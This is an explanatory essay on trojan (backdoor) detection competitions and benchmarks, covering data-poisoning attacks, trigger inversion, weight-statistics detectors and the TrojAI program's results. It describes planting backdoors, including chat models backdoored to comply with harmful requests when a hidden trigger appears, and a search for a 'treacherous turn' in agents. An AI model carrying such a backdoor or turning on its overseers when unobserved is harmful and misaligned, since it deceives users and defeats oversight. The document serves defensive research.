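# Trojan detection competitions as evidence on naming unknown behaviors from model internals

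## Trojans, triggers and the problem of naming a hidden behavior

A trojan, which many researchers call a backdoor, is a hidden behavior planted in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. Without the trigger the network works as its users expect, so ordinary testing gives them no reason for suspicion. Since 2019, when a US intelligence research agency announced a program on the subject, government and academic groups have planted trojans in thousands of networks and invited outside teams to find them. Because the organizers know what they planted, they can measure how well current methods use a network's internals to state correctly what it will do, which is otherwise hard to measure.

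The standard example is a street sign classifier from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). It labeled photographs of US signs correctly, except that it labeled a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed limit sign. The sticky note is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target output, meaning whatever the network produces when the trigger is present. On pictures without the note, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Gu and colleagues planted the behavior by poisoning the training data. They added pictures that had the trigger and the wrong label, then trained the network as usual.

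They also defined the attack formally. For an input x, let P(x) equal 1 if x contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and let l(x) be the label the attacker wants for x. The attacked network must meet two conditions. Its accuracy on the user's own test images must reach the threshold the user demands, and for every x with P(x) = 1, it must output l(x), which must differ from what an honestly trained network would output. The pair (P, l) is the trojan, and a solver (the person, team or program looking for it) tries to recover as much of that pair as the task requires.

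P can be more specific than "there is a yellow note in the picture". *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US program, describes networks in which a colored patch changes the label only on objects of one class, only in one part of the image, or only if the patch is red. To train the class-specific kind, the organizers also put the patch on objects of other classes and left those labels correct, so that the network had to learn the combination of patch and class. An attacker also doesn't have to add anything to the scene. *TrojAI*, IARPA's web page for the same program, gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, but that an attacker has trained to classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

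### What is inside a network

"Model internals" covers the numbers between input and output. In the notation of Gu and colleagues, layer i of a network computes

a_i = φ(w_i a_(i−1) + b_i)

which means: take the outputs of the previous layer, multiply them by the weights w_i, add the biases b_i, and apply a fixed nonlinear function φ. The weights and biases are what training adjusts. Afterwards they stay the same whatever picture comes in. The outputs a_i are the activations, and they differ for every input. Gradients are rates of change: how much the score for "speed limit" would rise if one pixel, or one weight, changed slightly.

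Weights, activations and gradients support different kinds of search. In weight analysis, a solver computes statistics of the weights without running the network. Activations require inputs, and a solver who doesn't have the trigger can only record activations on inputs that don't set off the trojan. Gradients let a solver search backward from a suspected output to an input that produces it, which is called trigger inversion. This suits images because a small change in a pixel's brightness produces a small change in the score. Text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words) with no small steps between them, so methods built for images need reworking.

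A solver may also have a reference model, a related network without the trojan under study, to compare with the suspect. The comparison helps more when the two networks are closely related. As Reese and colleagues explain, two networks trained from scratch start from different random weights and end up with very different ones, so a difference between them means little. If an attacker has planted the trojan by training a public network a little further, most weights barely change, and subtracting the original weights from the suspect's leaves much less to search.

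### Why test on planted behaviors

Naturally occurring flaws would be the more realistic test, but there is no known correct answer to check against. If an interpretability tool suggests that a classifier confuses wet roads with rivers, it may have found a cause, or it may have produced a picture that happens to look like one to the person reading it. With a trojan, the organizers can check because they planted it. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the main argument for the method. Searching for trojans resembles searching for unknown bugs, but the facilitators can tell whether an interpretation is causally correct. The paper presents the method only as a basic sanity check, since many real bugs won't look like trojans.

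The ground truth is also incomplete, because organizers know which networks they poisoned but not whether the others are free of flaws. Reese and colleagues point out that a network that keeps mislabeling one category might contain a trojan or might just be badly trained, and their detectors raised false alarms over ordinary errors throughout the program.

Many people who want to read behavior from internals worry more about proxy goals than about saboteurs. A proxy goal is an aim that a network learned because it coincided with the intended aim during training, and that the network pursues even when the two differ. If developers train a program to reach the exit of a maze, and every exit in training is green, the program may have learned to head for green things, which will show only in a maze with a red exit and a green wall. Nobody planted or recorded that aim. The image classifiers in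 the US program had a simpler, related problem. They learned shortcuts from their data, such as an association between cows and grass, though a classifier that relies on grass is using a bad cue and has no aim in any interesting sense.

### How much the solver has to state

The competitions differ a good deal in what counts as an answer. Imagine that a solver receives the street-sign network with no explanation.

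At a minimum, the solver could say that the network contains a trojan. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, set this detection task in a 2022 competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Teams received 1,000 image classifiers, half of them trojaned, with labels showing which, and had to score other networks whose labels the organizers withheld. This is an ordinary classification problem in which each input is an entire network. A detector can do well by picking up some statistical trace of the poisoning, without identifying what the trojan does.

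The usual metric here is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned network a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose a detector gives two trojaned networks scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The trojaned network has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one trojaned and one clean network (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Guessing gives 50%, according to the challenge's rules page, *Tracks*.

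AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks the networks. A detector that gave every trojaned network 0.52 and every clean one 0.51 would score 100%, even though a threshold of 0.5 would flag them all. The US program started with cross-entropy, which severely penalizes confident mistakes, but came to prefer AUROC because teams were spending much of their effort adjusting their probabilities when their rankings were already decent. However, even a perfect AUROC gives no information about P or l.

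Next, the solver could name the output the trojan affects, in this case "speed limit". This was a separate task in the 2022 challenge, and the organizers told teams that every network in it contained a trojan. The solver picks the answer from a short list of labels. Handwritten digits have ten labels, so a random guess is right one time in ten.

Stating the trigger takes more work, and competitions have asked for it in different forms. For images, Mazeika and colleagues asked for a mask, the rectangle of pixels that the trigger patch covers, but not the colored pattern inside it. For text, the next year's challenge, hosted on CodaLab, used one language model containing 1,000 trojans, each a pair of a trigger text and a target text (CodaLab, 2023). The organizers disclosed all 100 target texts and asked for the ten trigger strings for each.

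The number of possible answers is now enormous. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes another competition, whose organizers hid a trigger in each of five chat models. The models refused harmful requests unless the trigger was added. Solvers could submit strings of up to 15 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, which allows more than 10^67 strings of the full length. Success also becomes ambiguous, because a string that nobody planted may produce the target output. This competition rewarded any string that worked, while the 2023 challenge also scored how closely the guesses matched the planted text.

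A person may not understand a trigger from a list of pixels or tokens, so some tests require it in words. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. One made the classifier answer "cicada" for any photograph that naturally contained a fork. The right answer here is the concept "fork" rather than a particular patch, since forks come in all shapes and positions. The tools under test used feature synthesis, which generates images that strongly affect the network. People then looked at the images and picked the trigger from eight options, where chance is 12.5%. Picking from a list is easier than naming, and the 2024 competition that followed added four triggers that contestants had to name without a list, knowing only the target class.

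The hardest task is to identify the behavior when the organizers have disclosed neither the input nor the output. This is easier for an image classifier, because a solver can take each label in turn, search for a small patch that pushes every picture to that label, and check whether one label is much easier to reach than the rest. Neural Cleanse, an early detection method, works this way. The method needs a list of possible outputs to try, which a language model doesn't have. Reese and colleagues describe trojaned language models that answered a question correctly and then added an advertisement for a fictional product related to it. The models invented advertisements that had not appeared in training, so there is no fixed text to search for. A full answer would have to describe the general behavior, with something like "after this phrase, the model starts advertising products".

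In the US program, solvers faced trojans under roughly these conditions but had to return only a probability. In the 2022 challenge, solvers knew the form of the behavior from the rules (an image patch forces one fixed label), but they had to work out the label and the patch's position. None of the competitions below required solvers to describe a behavior whose form was also unknown.

### The competitions

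The 2023 challenge offered two model sizes so that more teams could take part (NeurIPS, *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)*, 2023). Its networks came from the Pythia family of language models, according to *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, an account by one of the participating teams. The two 2024 events were part of SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. In the US program, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests for IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity.

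| Year | Competition or benchmark, and organizer | Networks | What organizers disclosed | What solvers had to state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2024 | TrojAI; IARPA with NIST | Image classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents, security classifiers, text models | Example networks labeled trojaned or clean, fewer in later rounds | Probability that a network contains a trojan; in some late rounds, a repaired network instead |
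| 2022 | Trojan Detection Challenge; Mazeika and colleagues | Small image classifiers | Labeled example networks; type of trigger | By task: trojaned or clean; target label; position and shape of the patch |
| 2023 | Feature synthesis benchmark; Casper and colleagues | One photograph classifier with 12 trojans | Synthesized images and eight candidate triggers | Which candidate is the trigger |
| 2023 | Trojan Detection Challenge, language model edition; Mazeika and others | Pythia language models | All target texts; 200 complete trojans as examples | Trigger texts, 20 guesses for each target text |
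| 2024 | SaTML CNN Interpretability Competition; Casper and colleagues | The 2023 photograph classifier | Target classes; triggers of 12 trojans, with four more kept secret | Images or captions from which other people could pick the 12 triggers; names of the four secret ones |
| 2024 | SaTML backdoor competition; Rando and colleagues | Five chat models built on Llama-2 | The hidden behavior (compliance with harmful requests) and a model that scores how safe an answer is | One string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model |

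## Detecting and locating triggers in image classifiers: the 2022 challenge

The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge had three tasks on similar image classifiers, and each required solvers to state something different about the trojan. This makes the tasks easier to compare than scores from separate competitions.

Mazeika and colleagues trained the classifiers on four standard datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), and German traffic signs (GTSRB). Each trojaned network had one of two kinds of trigger. A patch trigger is a rectangle of random pixels that covers part of the image, and its position and size differ from network to network. A blended trigger is a noise pattern that the attacker mixes into the whole image. Either kind made the network output one fixed label, whatever the image showed.

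For the detection task, the organizers trained 3,000 networks, including the 1,000 labeled examples that teams received. The other two tasks, naming the target label and locating the trigger, had 2,000 networks each. All of these contained trojans, and teams received the answers for 500 in each set. The location task used only patch triggers. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *FAQ*, the organizers barred teams from training extra networks, because that would have favored teams with more computing power, but let them use as many ordinary images as they liked. Seventy teams submitted answers.

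| Task | Answer for each network | Best score | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A score for how likely it is to contain a trojan | 99.98% AUROC | 73.7% |
| Target label | One label | 98.6% accuracy | 55.7% |
| Trigger location | The pixels that the patch covers | 28.4% overlap | 6.6% |

A team from the trading company Exness won the detection task, and a team called HRI won the other two. The winning detection score, an AUROC of 99.98%, is nearly perfect. The test set had 500 trojaned and 500 clean networks, which makes 250,000 pairs of one trojaned and one clean network, and the Exness detector put only about 50 of those pairs in the wrong order. The target-label score is also very high compared with random guessing, which would get only about 6% right, averaged over the four datasets.

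The baselines were existing detectors, and Neural Cleanse was the best of them in all three tasks. Progress does not fully explain the gap between 73.7% and 99.98%.

The organizers deliberately made the trojans harder for existing detectors to find. They also wrote their own version of Neural Cleanse and adapted another baseline, ABS, to fit the networks. They had not yet asked the original developers to check either implementation when Mazeika (2022) described this on the competition forum in *Primary Round Concluded*. The winners' absolute scores are therefore more informative than their lead over the baselines.

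### What an overlap of 28.4% means

The organizers called the location task "trigger synthesis" and asked for "reverse-engineered triggers" on the submission page, CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022). But participants submitted only the mask, not the pattern inside it.

The organizers scored masks by intersection over union (IoU). For a predicted region A and a true region B,

IoU = (number of pixels in both A and B) / (number of pixels in A or B or both)

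Suppose the true patch is a 6 by 6 square, and the solver predicts a square of the same size two pixels too far right and two too far down. The squares share a 4 by 4 block, or 16 pixels. Together they cover 36 + 36 − 16 = 56 pixels, so the IoU is 16/56, or 28.6%, almost exactly the winning score.

IoU penalizes small errors heavily when the patch is small. If the predicted square is shifted by one pixel both horizontally and vertically, the score drops to 25/47, or 53%. So the winning method could score 28.4% and still find roughly the right place. In the examples Mazeika and colleagues show, its masks usually overlap the true patch, while those of a weaker baseline often miss it. Because the 28.4% is a single figure for 1,000 networks, it could also combine some close matches with some complete misses.

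Locating the trigger is harder than naming the target label, partly because there are many more possible answers. A solver picks the label from at most 100 options, while a 32 by 32 image contains 278,784 different rectangles. Partial credit for a nearly correct location helps, but nothing in the image marks the edges of the patch.

Even a perfect mask would leave most of the trigger unknown. In the color networks of the location task, the organizers randomly set each of the three color channels in every trigger pixel to fully on or fully off. A 6 by 6 patch has 108 of these settings, so more than 10^32 patterns are possible. Someone who knew only the rectangle would have to search for a pattern that sets off the trojan.

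### Trigger inversion, step by step

Many teams searched for triggers by optimization, and most of these methods build on the idea in *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) that a trojan is a shortcut to its target label. Making a clean network classify a "7" as a "4" requires changing a good part of the picture. If the network has a trojan with "4" as its target label, a small patch is enough, and the same patch works on every other digit.

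The solver needs the network and some clean images, and begins by suspecting one label, say "4". The unknown trigger has two parts. The pattern Δ gives a color for every pixel, and the mask m gives every pixel a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the pattern replaces the original. Applying the trigger to an image x produces

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

at each pixel. Where m is 0 the image stays as it was, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it completely. If a pixel has brightness 0.2, the pattern has 1.0 there and the mask is 0.5, the result is 0.6. Real patches only need masks of 0 and 1, but the values in between let the solver use gradients to shrink the mask gradually.

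The solver then looks for the m and Δ that minimize

loss(4, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over the clean images. Here f(x′) is the network's prediction for the altered image. The loss is large when the network doesn't predict "4", so the first term pushes the search toward triggers that work. The second term is the size penalty: |m| is the sum of all the mask values, which for a mask of zeros and ones is just the number of pixels that the trigger covers. The number λ sets the balance between the two. Without the penalty, the search could simply paint a "4" over the whole image. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the trigger still changed the prediction on more than 99% of images.

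A small trigger for one label is only weak evidence of a trojan, because some labels are easier to reach than others even in a clean network. The solver therefore repeats the search for every label and compares the sizes. Suppose a network has five labels, and the smallest triggers for them have sizes 50, 54, 47, 52 and 12. The median size is 50. The distances from it are 0, 4, 3, 2 and 38, and the median distance is 3. Wang and colleagues multiply the median distance by 1.4826, a standard correction that makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and divide each distance by the result to get an anomaly index. The label with the trigger of size 12 has an index of about 8.5, and no other label has an index above 1. Wang and colleagues treat a label as the target of a trojan if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median.

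This procedure indicates whether a network has a trojan, which label the trojan targets, and what the trigger might be. In the original experiments, all six trojaned networks had an index above 3, and all their clean counterparts stayed below 2. The method identified target labels less precisely. In a face-recognition network with 1,283 labels, it flagged the right label along with 23 others. The search on that network took 5.2 hours because search time grows with the number of labels, but abandoning unpromising labels early cut this to 1.3 hours.

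The size penalty is also based on the assumption that the attacker's trigger is small. A blended trigger affects every pixel, so a method that looks for the smallest possible mask is poorly suited to finding it. Half the trojaned networks in the 2022 detection task had blended triggers.

### A trigger that works may not be the planted one

Trigger inversion searches for a small change to an image that makes the classifier output a given label. The location task required participants to find where the organizers had put the patch. Even a successful search can find a change in a different place.

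Wang and colleagues compared the triggers they recovered with the ones attackers had planted. In four networks with a white square in the corner, the recovered trigger appeared in the right place but was always smaller. In one face-recognition network, the planted square covered 576 pixels, while the recovered mask had a total size of 171. If that were 171 whole pixels inside the square, the IoU would be at most 171/576, or 30%, even though the trigger worked. In two other networks, which attackers had trojaned by a different method, the recovered trigger was less than a fifth the size of the original and in a different part of the image, so it could have scored zero in the location task.

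All of these triggers still produced the target label on more than 97.5% of images, slightly better than the originals. They also strongly activated the same neurons near the end of the network. Wang and colleagues attribute the mismatch partly to the size penalty, which removes pixels the network doesn't need, and partly to training, since a network may not learn the exact shape and color of the attacker's trigger.

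Mazeika and colleagues raise the same problem with their own task. An attacker who plants one trigger may inadvertently create several, so they think it may be unreasonable to expect a perfect IoU. To limit this, they trained the trojaned networks for specificity, meaning that a network should respond to its own trigger and behave normally on incorrect ones. They argue that this makes the location task well defined.

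*Tracks* describes a simple check for low specificity. The organizers put random triggers on ordinary images and averaged the network's predictions. If a network responds to almost any patch, the average leans heavily toward one label, which reveals the trojan.

Specificity training makes it more reasonable to treat the planted patch as the right answer, but it can't guarantee that there is only one. A network may ignore thousands of random patches and still respond to an unusual pattern that an optimizer finds by following gradients. Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* that trigger-like weaknesses also occur naturally, so some of these patterns may have nothing to do with the trojan. The low location scores therefore have at least two possible causes. The methods may have failed to find a working trigger, or they may have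 found one that didn't match the planted rectangle. IoU can't distinguish between these, and the organizers didn't score whether a submitted trigger worked.

Better optimization helped. The PurdueRutgers team combined two later inversion methods, one of them from Tao and colleagues, and reached 28.1% on location and 96.2% on target labels. HRI, which won both tasks, also relied partly on trigger inversion. Trigger inversion could therefore identify the target label almost every time, but it located the trigger much less accurately. This makes sense because a rough or partial trigger can still show which label is too easy to reach.

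### Detecting a trojan from weight statistics

The detection task doesn't require finding a trigger, and the Exness team's method didn't use one. The team computed simple summary statistics of the weights in each layer, joined them into one list of numbers per network, and trained simple regression models on the labeled examples.

Mazeika and colleagues don't list the statistics, but solvers in such competitions commonly use extreme values, averages and measures of spread. If a solver replaces each layer's weights with their mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum, a five-layer network is reduced from many thousands of weights to 20 numbers. This helps because each dataset had only 250 labeled networks, far too few to learn directly from every weight.

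Such a detector can be almost perfect without identifying the trigger or its effect. If the weights in the fourth layer had a standard deviation of at most 0.0500 in every clean network and at least 0.0501 in every trojaned one, a detector that read only this number would get an AUROC of 100%. It would give the same answer for a network that turns digits into "3" when there is a patch in the corner and for one that turns them into "7" when there is noise over the whole image.

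The mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of a layer's weights also contain no information about which weight connects to which, and what a network does depends on those connections. Randomly shuffling all the weights within a layer would leave all four unchanged, but the network would stop working. A solver therefore can't work out the trigger from these statistics, however good the detection score is.

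*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) later provided evidence that detection doesn't need this information. Its detector multiplies each of about 1,000 selected weights by a coefficient and adds up the results. On the 2022 networks, it was perfect for CIFAR-100 from the start but did badly on the rest, with an AUROC of 54% for digits, 71% for CIFAR-10 and 44% for traffic signs. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so the weight in a given position plays a different role in each network. Huster and colleagues then sorted the weights in each layer by size, which destroys most of the information about how the network is wired. The three low scores rose to 87%, 100% and 90%, respectively. These figures come from held-out parts of the labeled set, so they aren't directly comparable with the competition's.

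They also trained 400 networks on pictures of clothing, with two kinds of trigger, a checkerboard and a watermark. A detector trained on only one kind of trigger still recognized networks with the other, with an AUROC between 83% and 100%. This helps defenders, who don't know what trigger an attacker will choose, but it also means that what the detector learned was not specific to either trigger.

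Nobody seems to have a good explanation of what these methods detect. Huster and colleagues found that the overall sizes of the weights in trojaned and clean image classifiers from the US program overlapped so much that a threshold did no better than chance at separating them. This contradicts the natural guess that a trojaned network needs larger weights to react strongly to a small trigger. A more flexible classifier that used the size of each layer's weights separately reached 64% accuracy, so the sizes contained some information about trojans, but the researchers had no strong explanation for why.

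This leaves open the possibility that a detector picks up side effects of how the organizers made the networks. Early in the competition, for example, a participant found a loophole in the detection data. The organizers replaced the validation set and, in *Addition to the competition rules & new validation set* (2022), banned features that were clearly accidental, such as a count of training batches that some layers store. They still allowed anything derived from the trained weights, including weight statistics. However, they trained clean and trojaned networks by different procedures, so those statistics could carry traces of the procedure that help in the competition but are not much use elsewhere. Huster and colleagues also found that their method generally needs about 50 labeled networks that resemble the suspect network, which someone who has downloaded a single network from the internet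 may not have.

The Exness result also depended on more than weight statistics. In *What stands behind winning the Trojan Detection Challenge featured on the NeurIPS* (2022), Exness describes three different solutions to the detection task. Mazeika and colleagues report that the statistics performed strongly on digits and photographs, but don't mention the traffic-sign networks. They also note that most winning teams used different methods for different datasets.

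Before the competition, the organizers suggested on the Trojan Detection Challenge website that a highly refined understanding of trojan detection would probably require some understanding of what goes on inside a network. The winning scores show that detection didn't require that understanding of a network's internals, at least on these small classifiers.

### The final round

The organizers also ran a track in which teams tried to create trojans that known detectors would miss. For the final round, they used one of the most successful entries to produce 1,000 new digit classifiers, half of them trojaned, and asked teams to detect which ones. Of the three baselines, Neural Cleanse reached an AUROC of 60.3%, and the other two were at chance, with 49.8% and 49.0%. Two teams scored 100%, and Exness scored 99.7%. One of those two, IUB, used a deep network that took the classifiers' weights as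 input.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that new detectors may still find a trojan that evades existing ones, and that it may be difficult to plant a trojan without leaving a large mark on the weights. The result supports the first claim well. The evidence for the second is narrower, since all the networks in this round were small digit classifiers and all the trojans came from one method. The organizers also cite Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), who showed theoretically that in simple cases an attacker can build practically undetectable trojans.

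The rules also made the task easier by letting teams compare the unlabeled networks with each other, for instance by looking for clusters, though teams received no new labeled ones. A trace is much easier to notice when 500 trojaned networks from a single source share it than when there is only one suspect network to examine.

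## Judging models of unknown origin: IARPA's TrojAI program

An organization that downloads a model, or buys one from a contractor, usually has only that one network and never sees the training data. IARPA designed the TrojAI program for this situation. The agency wanted software that could inspect a finished model and warn of a trojan before anyone used it.

IARPA held a meeting for potential bidders in February 2019 and called for proposals that May. Work began in 2020 under four main contractors: the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, the security contractor Peraton and the research institute SRI International. Their teams included university groups, among them Purdue and Indiana University. NIST ran the tests with Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories. In 2022 IARPA extended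 the program to more kinds of AI and to removing trojans as well as detecting them. The final report is dated January 23, 2026.

### Testing detectors on hidden models

Each team packaged its detector as a self-contained program and shared it with NIST. NIST's server ran the detector on neural networks the team had never seen, inside a virtual machine with no network access, and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit about twice a day. In most rounds NIST split the neural networks into a public training set with labels, a hidden test set that determined the score, and a hidden holdout set for checking whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set.

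Reese and colleagues explain that the program wanted automatic tools, and sending the test networks to the teams would have let people solve cases by hand. Someone who studied a network's inputs and outputs might also have worked out what its trojan did, but such human inspection was outside the program's scope.

For each network, a detector returned a single probability that the network contained a trojan. In every detection round, the leaderboard scored only this probability. Many detectors reconstructed candidate triggers along the way, but they got no credit for naming the trigger or the target output.

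In the repair rounds of 2024, teams returned a network with its trojan removed or weakened, and NIST scored them on fidelity:

fidelity = (A_before − A_after) / A_before × C_after / C_before

A is the share of triggered inputs on which the trojan works, and C is the network's accuracy on ordinary inputs. If a repair cuts A from 100% to 20% and lowers C from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. SRI's best method scored above 0.9 on image classifiers. On language models, the top entry in a leaderboard snapshot scored 0.52, and its repaired models still responded to the trigger 66% of the time.

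Removing a trojan doesn't require knowing what it was, either. SEAM, a method from the program, retrains a network on randomly labeled data until it loses both the trojan and the ability to do its normal task, then restores that ability by training it on a small set of correctly labeled examples.

### From traffic signs to agents

The evaluators trained 19,264 networks for the program, about half of them with trojans. The first rounds, in 2020, used networks that classified traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. The triggers were colored polygons or photo filters that tinted the whole image, and one network could have up to four triggers. Text models followed in 2021, with words or short phrases as triggers. In 2022 the program added object detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image. A trigger could make them mislabel an object, miss it, put its box in the wrong place or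 detect an object that wasn't there.

The cybersecurity rounds, from late 2022, used networks that classify files or internet traffic as harmless or malicious. The PDF classifier, for example, received 135 numbers describing a document, such as its page count. The trigger was a particular combination of values for 3 to 30 of those numbers, and the evaluators checked that a real PDF could have those values.

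Teams also had fewer and fewer labeled examples to learn from, from 1,000 in the first round to 12 in the language-model round of April 2024. The evaluators reduced the number to push teams toward detectors that would work for a buyer with few examples for comparison.

The reinforcement-learning rounds of 2023 and 2024 are the closest to the problem of reading an aim from a network, because their trojans changed what an agent headed for. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and training strengthens whatever earns reward. In LavaWorld, the agent must cross a grid to a green square by passing through the only gap in a line of lava. It sees only the 7 by 7 block of squares in front of it, encoded as numbers. To plant the trojan, the evaluators chose some episodes in which they multiplied those numbers by a constant, added another, and rewarded the agent for entering the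 lava. The trained agent walked into lava when its input was altered this way and otherwise went to the green square.

That trigger would require an attacker to tamper with the signal between sensor and network. The evaluators therefore built environments in which the trigger could occur naturally. In Randomized LavaWorld, the trigger was a cross of five lava squares, and training rewarded the agent for entering one of those squares once it had seen the cross. In Colorful Memory, an agent has to remember an object from the start of a corridor and choose the matching one at the end. When the trigger, a pattern of wall colors, was present, training rewarded the agent for choosing the wrong object. A simulated wheeled robot learned to chase an obstacle instead of its target whenever other moving objects flanked or followed it.

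The evaluators also tested whether ordinary training could produce a change of behavior that nobody had planted. Nick Bostrom's term "treacherous turn" describes a system that behaves well while its overseers can stop it and pursues something else once they can't. The team built simple environments with a signal representing an observer and rewards that favored such a turn. They saw no treacherous turn emerge, though they could easily plant similar behavior by poisoning the training data. The program's evidence on agents therefore comes from deliberately planted behavior.

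SRI's detector for these agents measured how strongly each part of an observation influenced the agent's choice of action and its estimate of future reward. Reese and colleagues show an example in which lava counted against moving forward for a clean agent but not for a trojaned one, even though the trigger was absent. SRI computed these influences over many ordinary situations and used them to train a classifier on agents labeled clean or trojaned. The classifier reached an AUROC of 99% on LavaWorld, and 98% on Randomized LavaWorld without any adjustment.

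This is more informative than most weight statistics because it suggests that the agent has stopped avoiding lava. But it is informative only to someone who already knows which squares are lava and that an agent should avoid them, and the detector itself still returned a probability.

### How well the detectors worked

The table gives the best AUROC that Reese and colleagues report for each of the two main approaches in rounds from 2022 on.

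| Round | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Text models (three tasks combined), January 2022 | 92% | 77% |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 96% | 96% |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 86% | 99% |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 93% | 75% |
| LavaWorld, July 2023 | 100% | 100% |
| Randomized LavaWorld, August 2023 | 100% | 95% |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 99% | 99% |
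| Network traffic, February 2024 | 71% | 72% |
| Language models, April 2024 | 100% | none given |

In the earlier rounds, trigger inversion reached 91% to 93% on image classifiers and 92% to 95% on text models.

These are good scores, but they come from collections in which half the networks had trojans. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In a collection of 1,000 models, 10 of them trojaned, it would catch 9 trojaned models and raise 99 false alarms. A buyer would then need some other way to check each alarm, because a probability alone doesn't show which alarms are real.

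### Linear weight classification

Huster and colleagues' linear classifier, which also worked on the 2022 networks, is a good example of weight analysis because each step is simple. Suppose an attacker made the suspect network by training a public model a little further.

The detector first subtracts the public model's weights from those of the model being tested. If one weight is 0.300 in the public model, 0.301 in a clean descendant and 0.312 in a trojaned one, the two descendants' raw values are almost the same, but the trojaned model's change is 12 times as large (0.012 versus 0.001). The detector then rescales each tensor (a block of weights, such as those of one layer) so that blocks with large values don't dominate the others.

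A network has far too many weights to use them all. The detector tests each tensor separately and keeps the 25 that best distinguish the labeled clean and trojaned examples. Within these it ranks individual weights by |AUROC − 0.5|, since a weight that is reliably lower in trojaned networks is as useful as one that is reliably higher, and keeps the top 1,000. It then fits a logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(c · t + b))

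Here t is the list of selected weights, c has one coefficient for each weight, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability of a trojan. Training on the labeled examples determines c and b.

Networks that started from different random weights, like those of the 2022 challenge, have no common model to subtract, but sorting their weights by size helped. But on TrojAI's traffic-sign classifiers of September 2022, sorting lowered AUROC from 100% to 80% for one architecture and from 98% to 81% for another. Many TrojAI networks came from pretrained models, so a weight in a given position probably played a similar role in each of them, and sorting discards that information.

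The classifier did very well in several rounds, including 99% on those traffic signs. In the object-detection round of February 2023, however, all seven versions scored between 51% and 56%, barely better than guessing, while the best other method reached 93%. The classifier had scored 96% in the previous object-detection round. The two rounds differed mainly in how varied the networks were. The earlier round used two architectures and one dataset, and the later one mixed several of each. A linear rule over particular weights depends on the new network resembling the labeled ones.

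Model size is another problem. A trojan has to change some weights noticeably in a small network, but a large network can spread the same effect over many tiny changes, each well within normal variation. Reese and colleagues found that detection got worse as models grew, even with the same data and type of trigger. They advise caution about this result for two reasons. A larger model gives the detector more features to choose from, so it needs more labeled examples, and architectures differ in how visible their trojans are. The language-model rounds had both problems, with billions of weights and about a dozen examples.

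Analyzing a model's weights can occasionally reveal part of what a trojan does. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) describes a test of a classifier's final layer, where each label has its own row of weights. If a trigger sends every kind of picture to one label, that label's weights must respond to a much wider range of features than the others, and they tend to be higher on average. Suppose the row sums for five labels are 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 3.4. A standard outlier test, Dixon's Q, divides the gap between the highest value and the next highest by the full range, which gives 1.2/1.5 = 0.8. A high value suggests that the last label is the trojan's target. The test doesn't identify the trigger, and it works less well for photo filters than for polygons because a filter changes each picture differently.

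### Why trigger inversion did better, and where it fails

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the program's competitive rounds, especially as models grew. It likely succeeded because it tests the suspect network directly. A team still needs some examples to set a threshold, but the main evidence is a small input change that reliably alters the network's output.

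The teams had to rework the basic search used in Neural Cleanse for nearly every new domain. Purdue's K-Arm kept shifting effort to the labels whose triggers were shrinking fastest, instead of searching every label in full. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99%. In object detection, existing scanners took about 50 hours per model, but the rules allowed only 10 minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN cut this to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most likely pairs of objects and on the boxes that responded most.

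For text classifiers, Purdue's PICCOLO replaced each unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which it could adjust gradually as it searched. It found words likely to be in the trigger, then checked whether the model was unusually sensitive to any of them. It wasn't designed to recover the exact trigger, because the trigger's length was unknown. PICCOLO scored around 90% on 3,839 models. A detector could therefore do well in TrojAI with an incomplete or approximate trigger, much as partial triggers were enough to identify target labels in the 2022 challenge.

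The label "trigger inversion" is too broad in these results. Reese and colleagues list SRI's LavaWorld scores under it, but say that SRI's method for such agents doesn't explicitly invert a trigger. The winning language-model method, described below, searched for the target output instead of the trigger.

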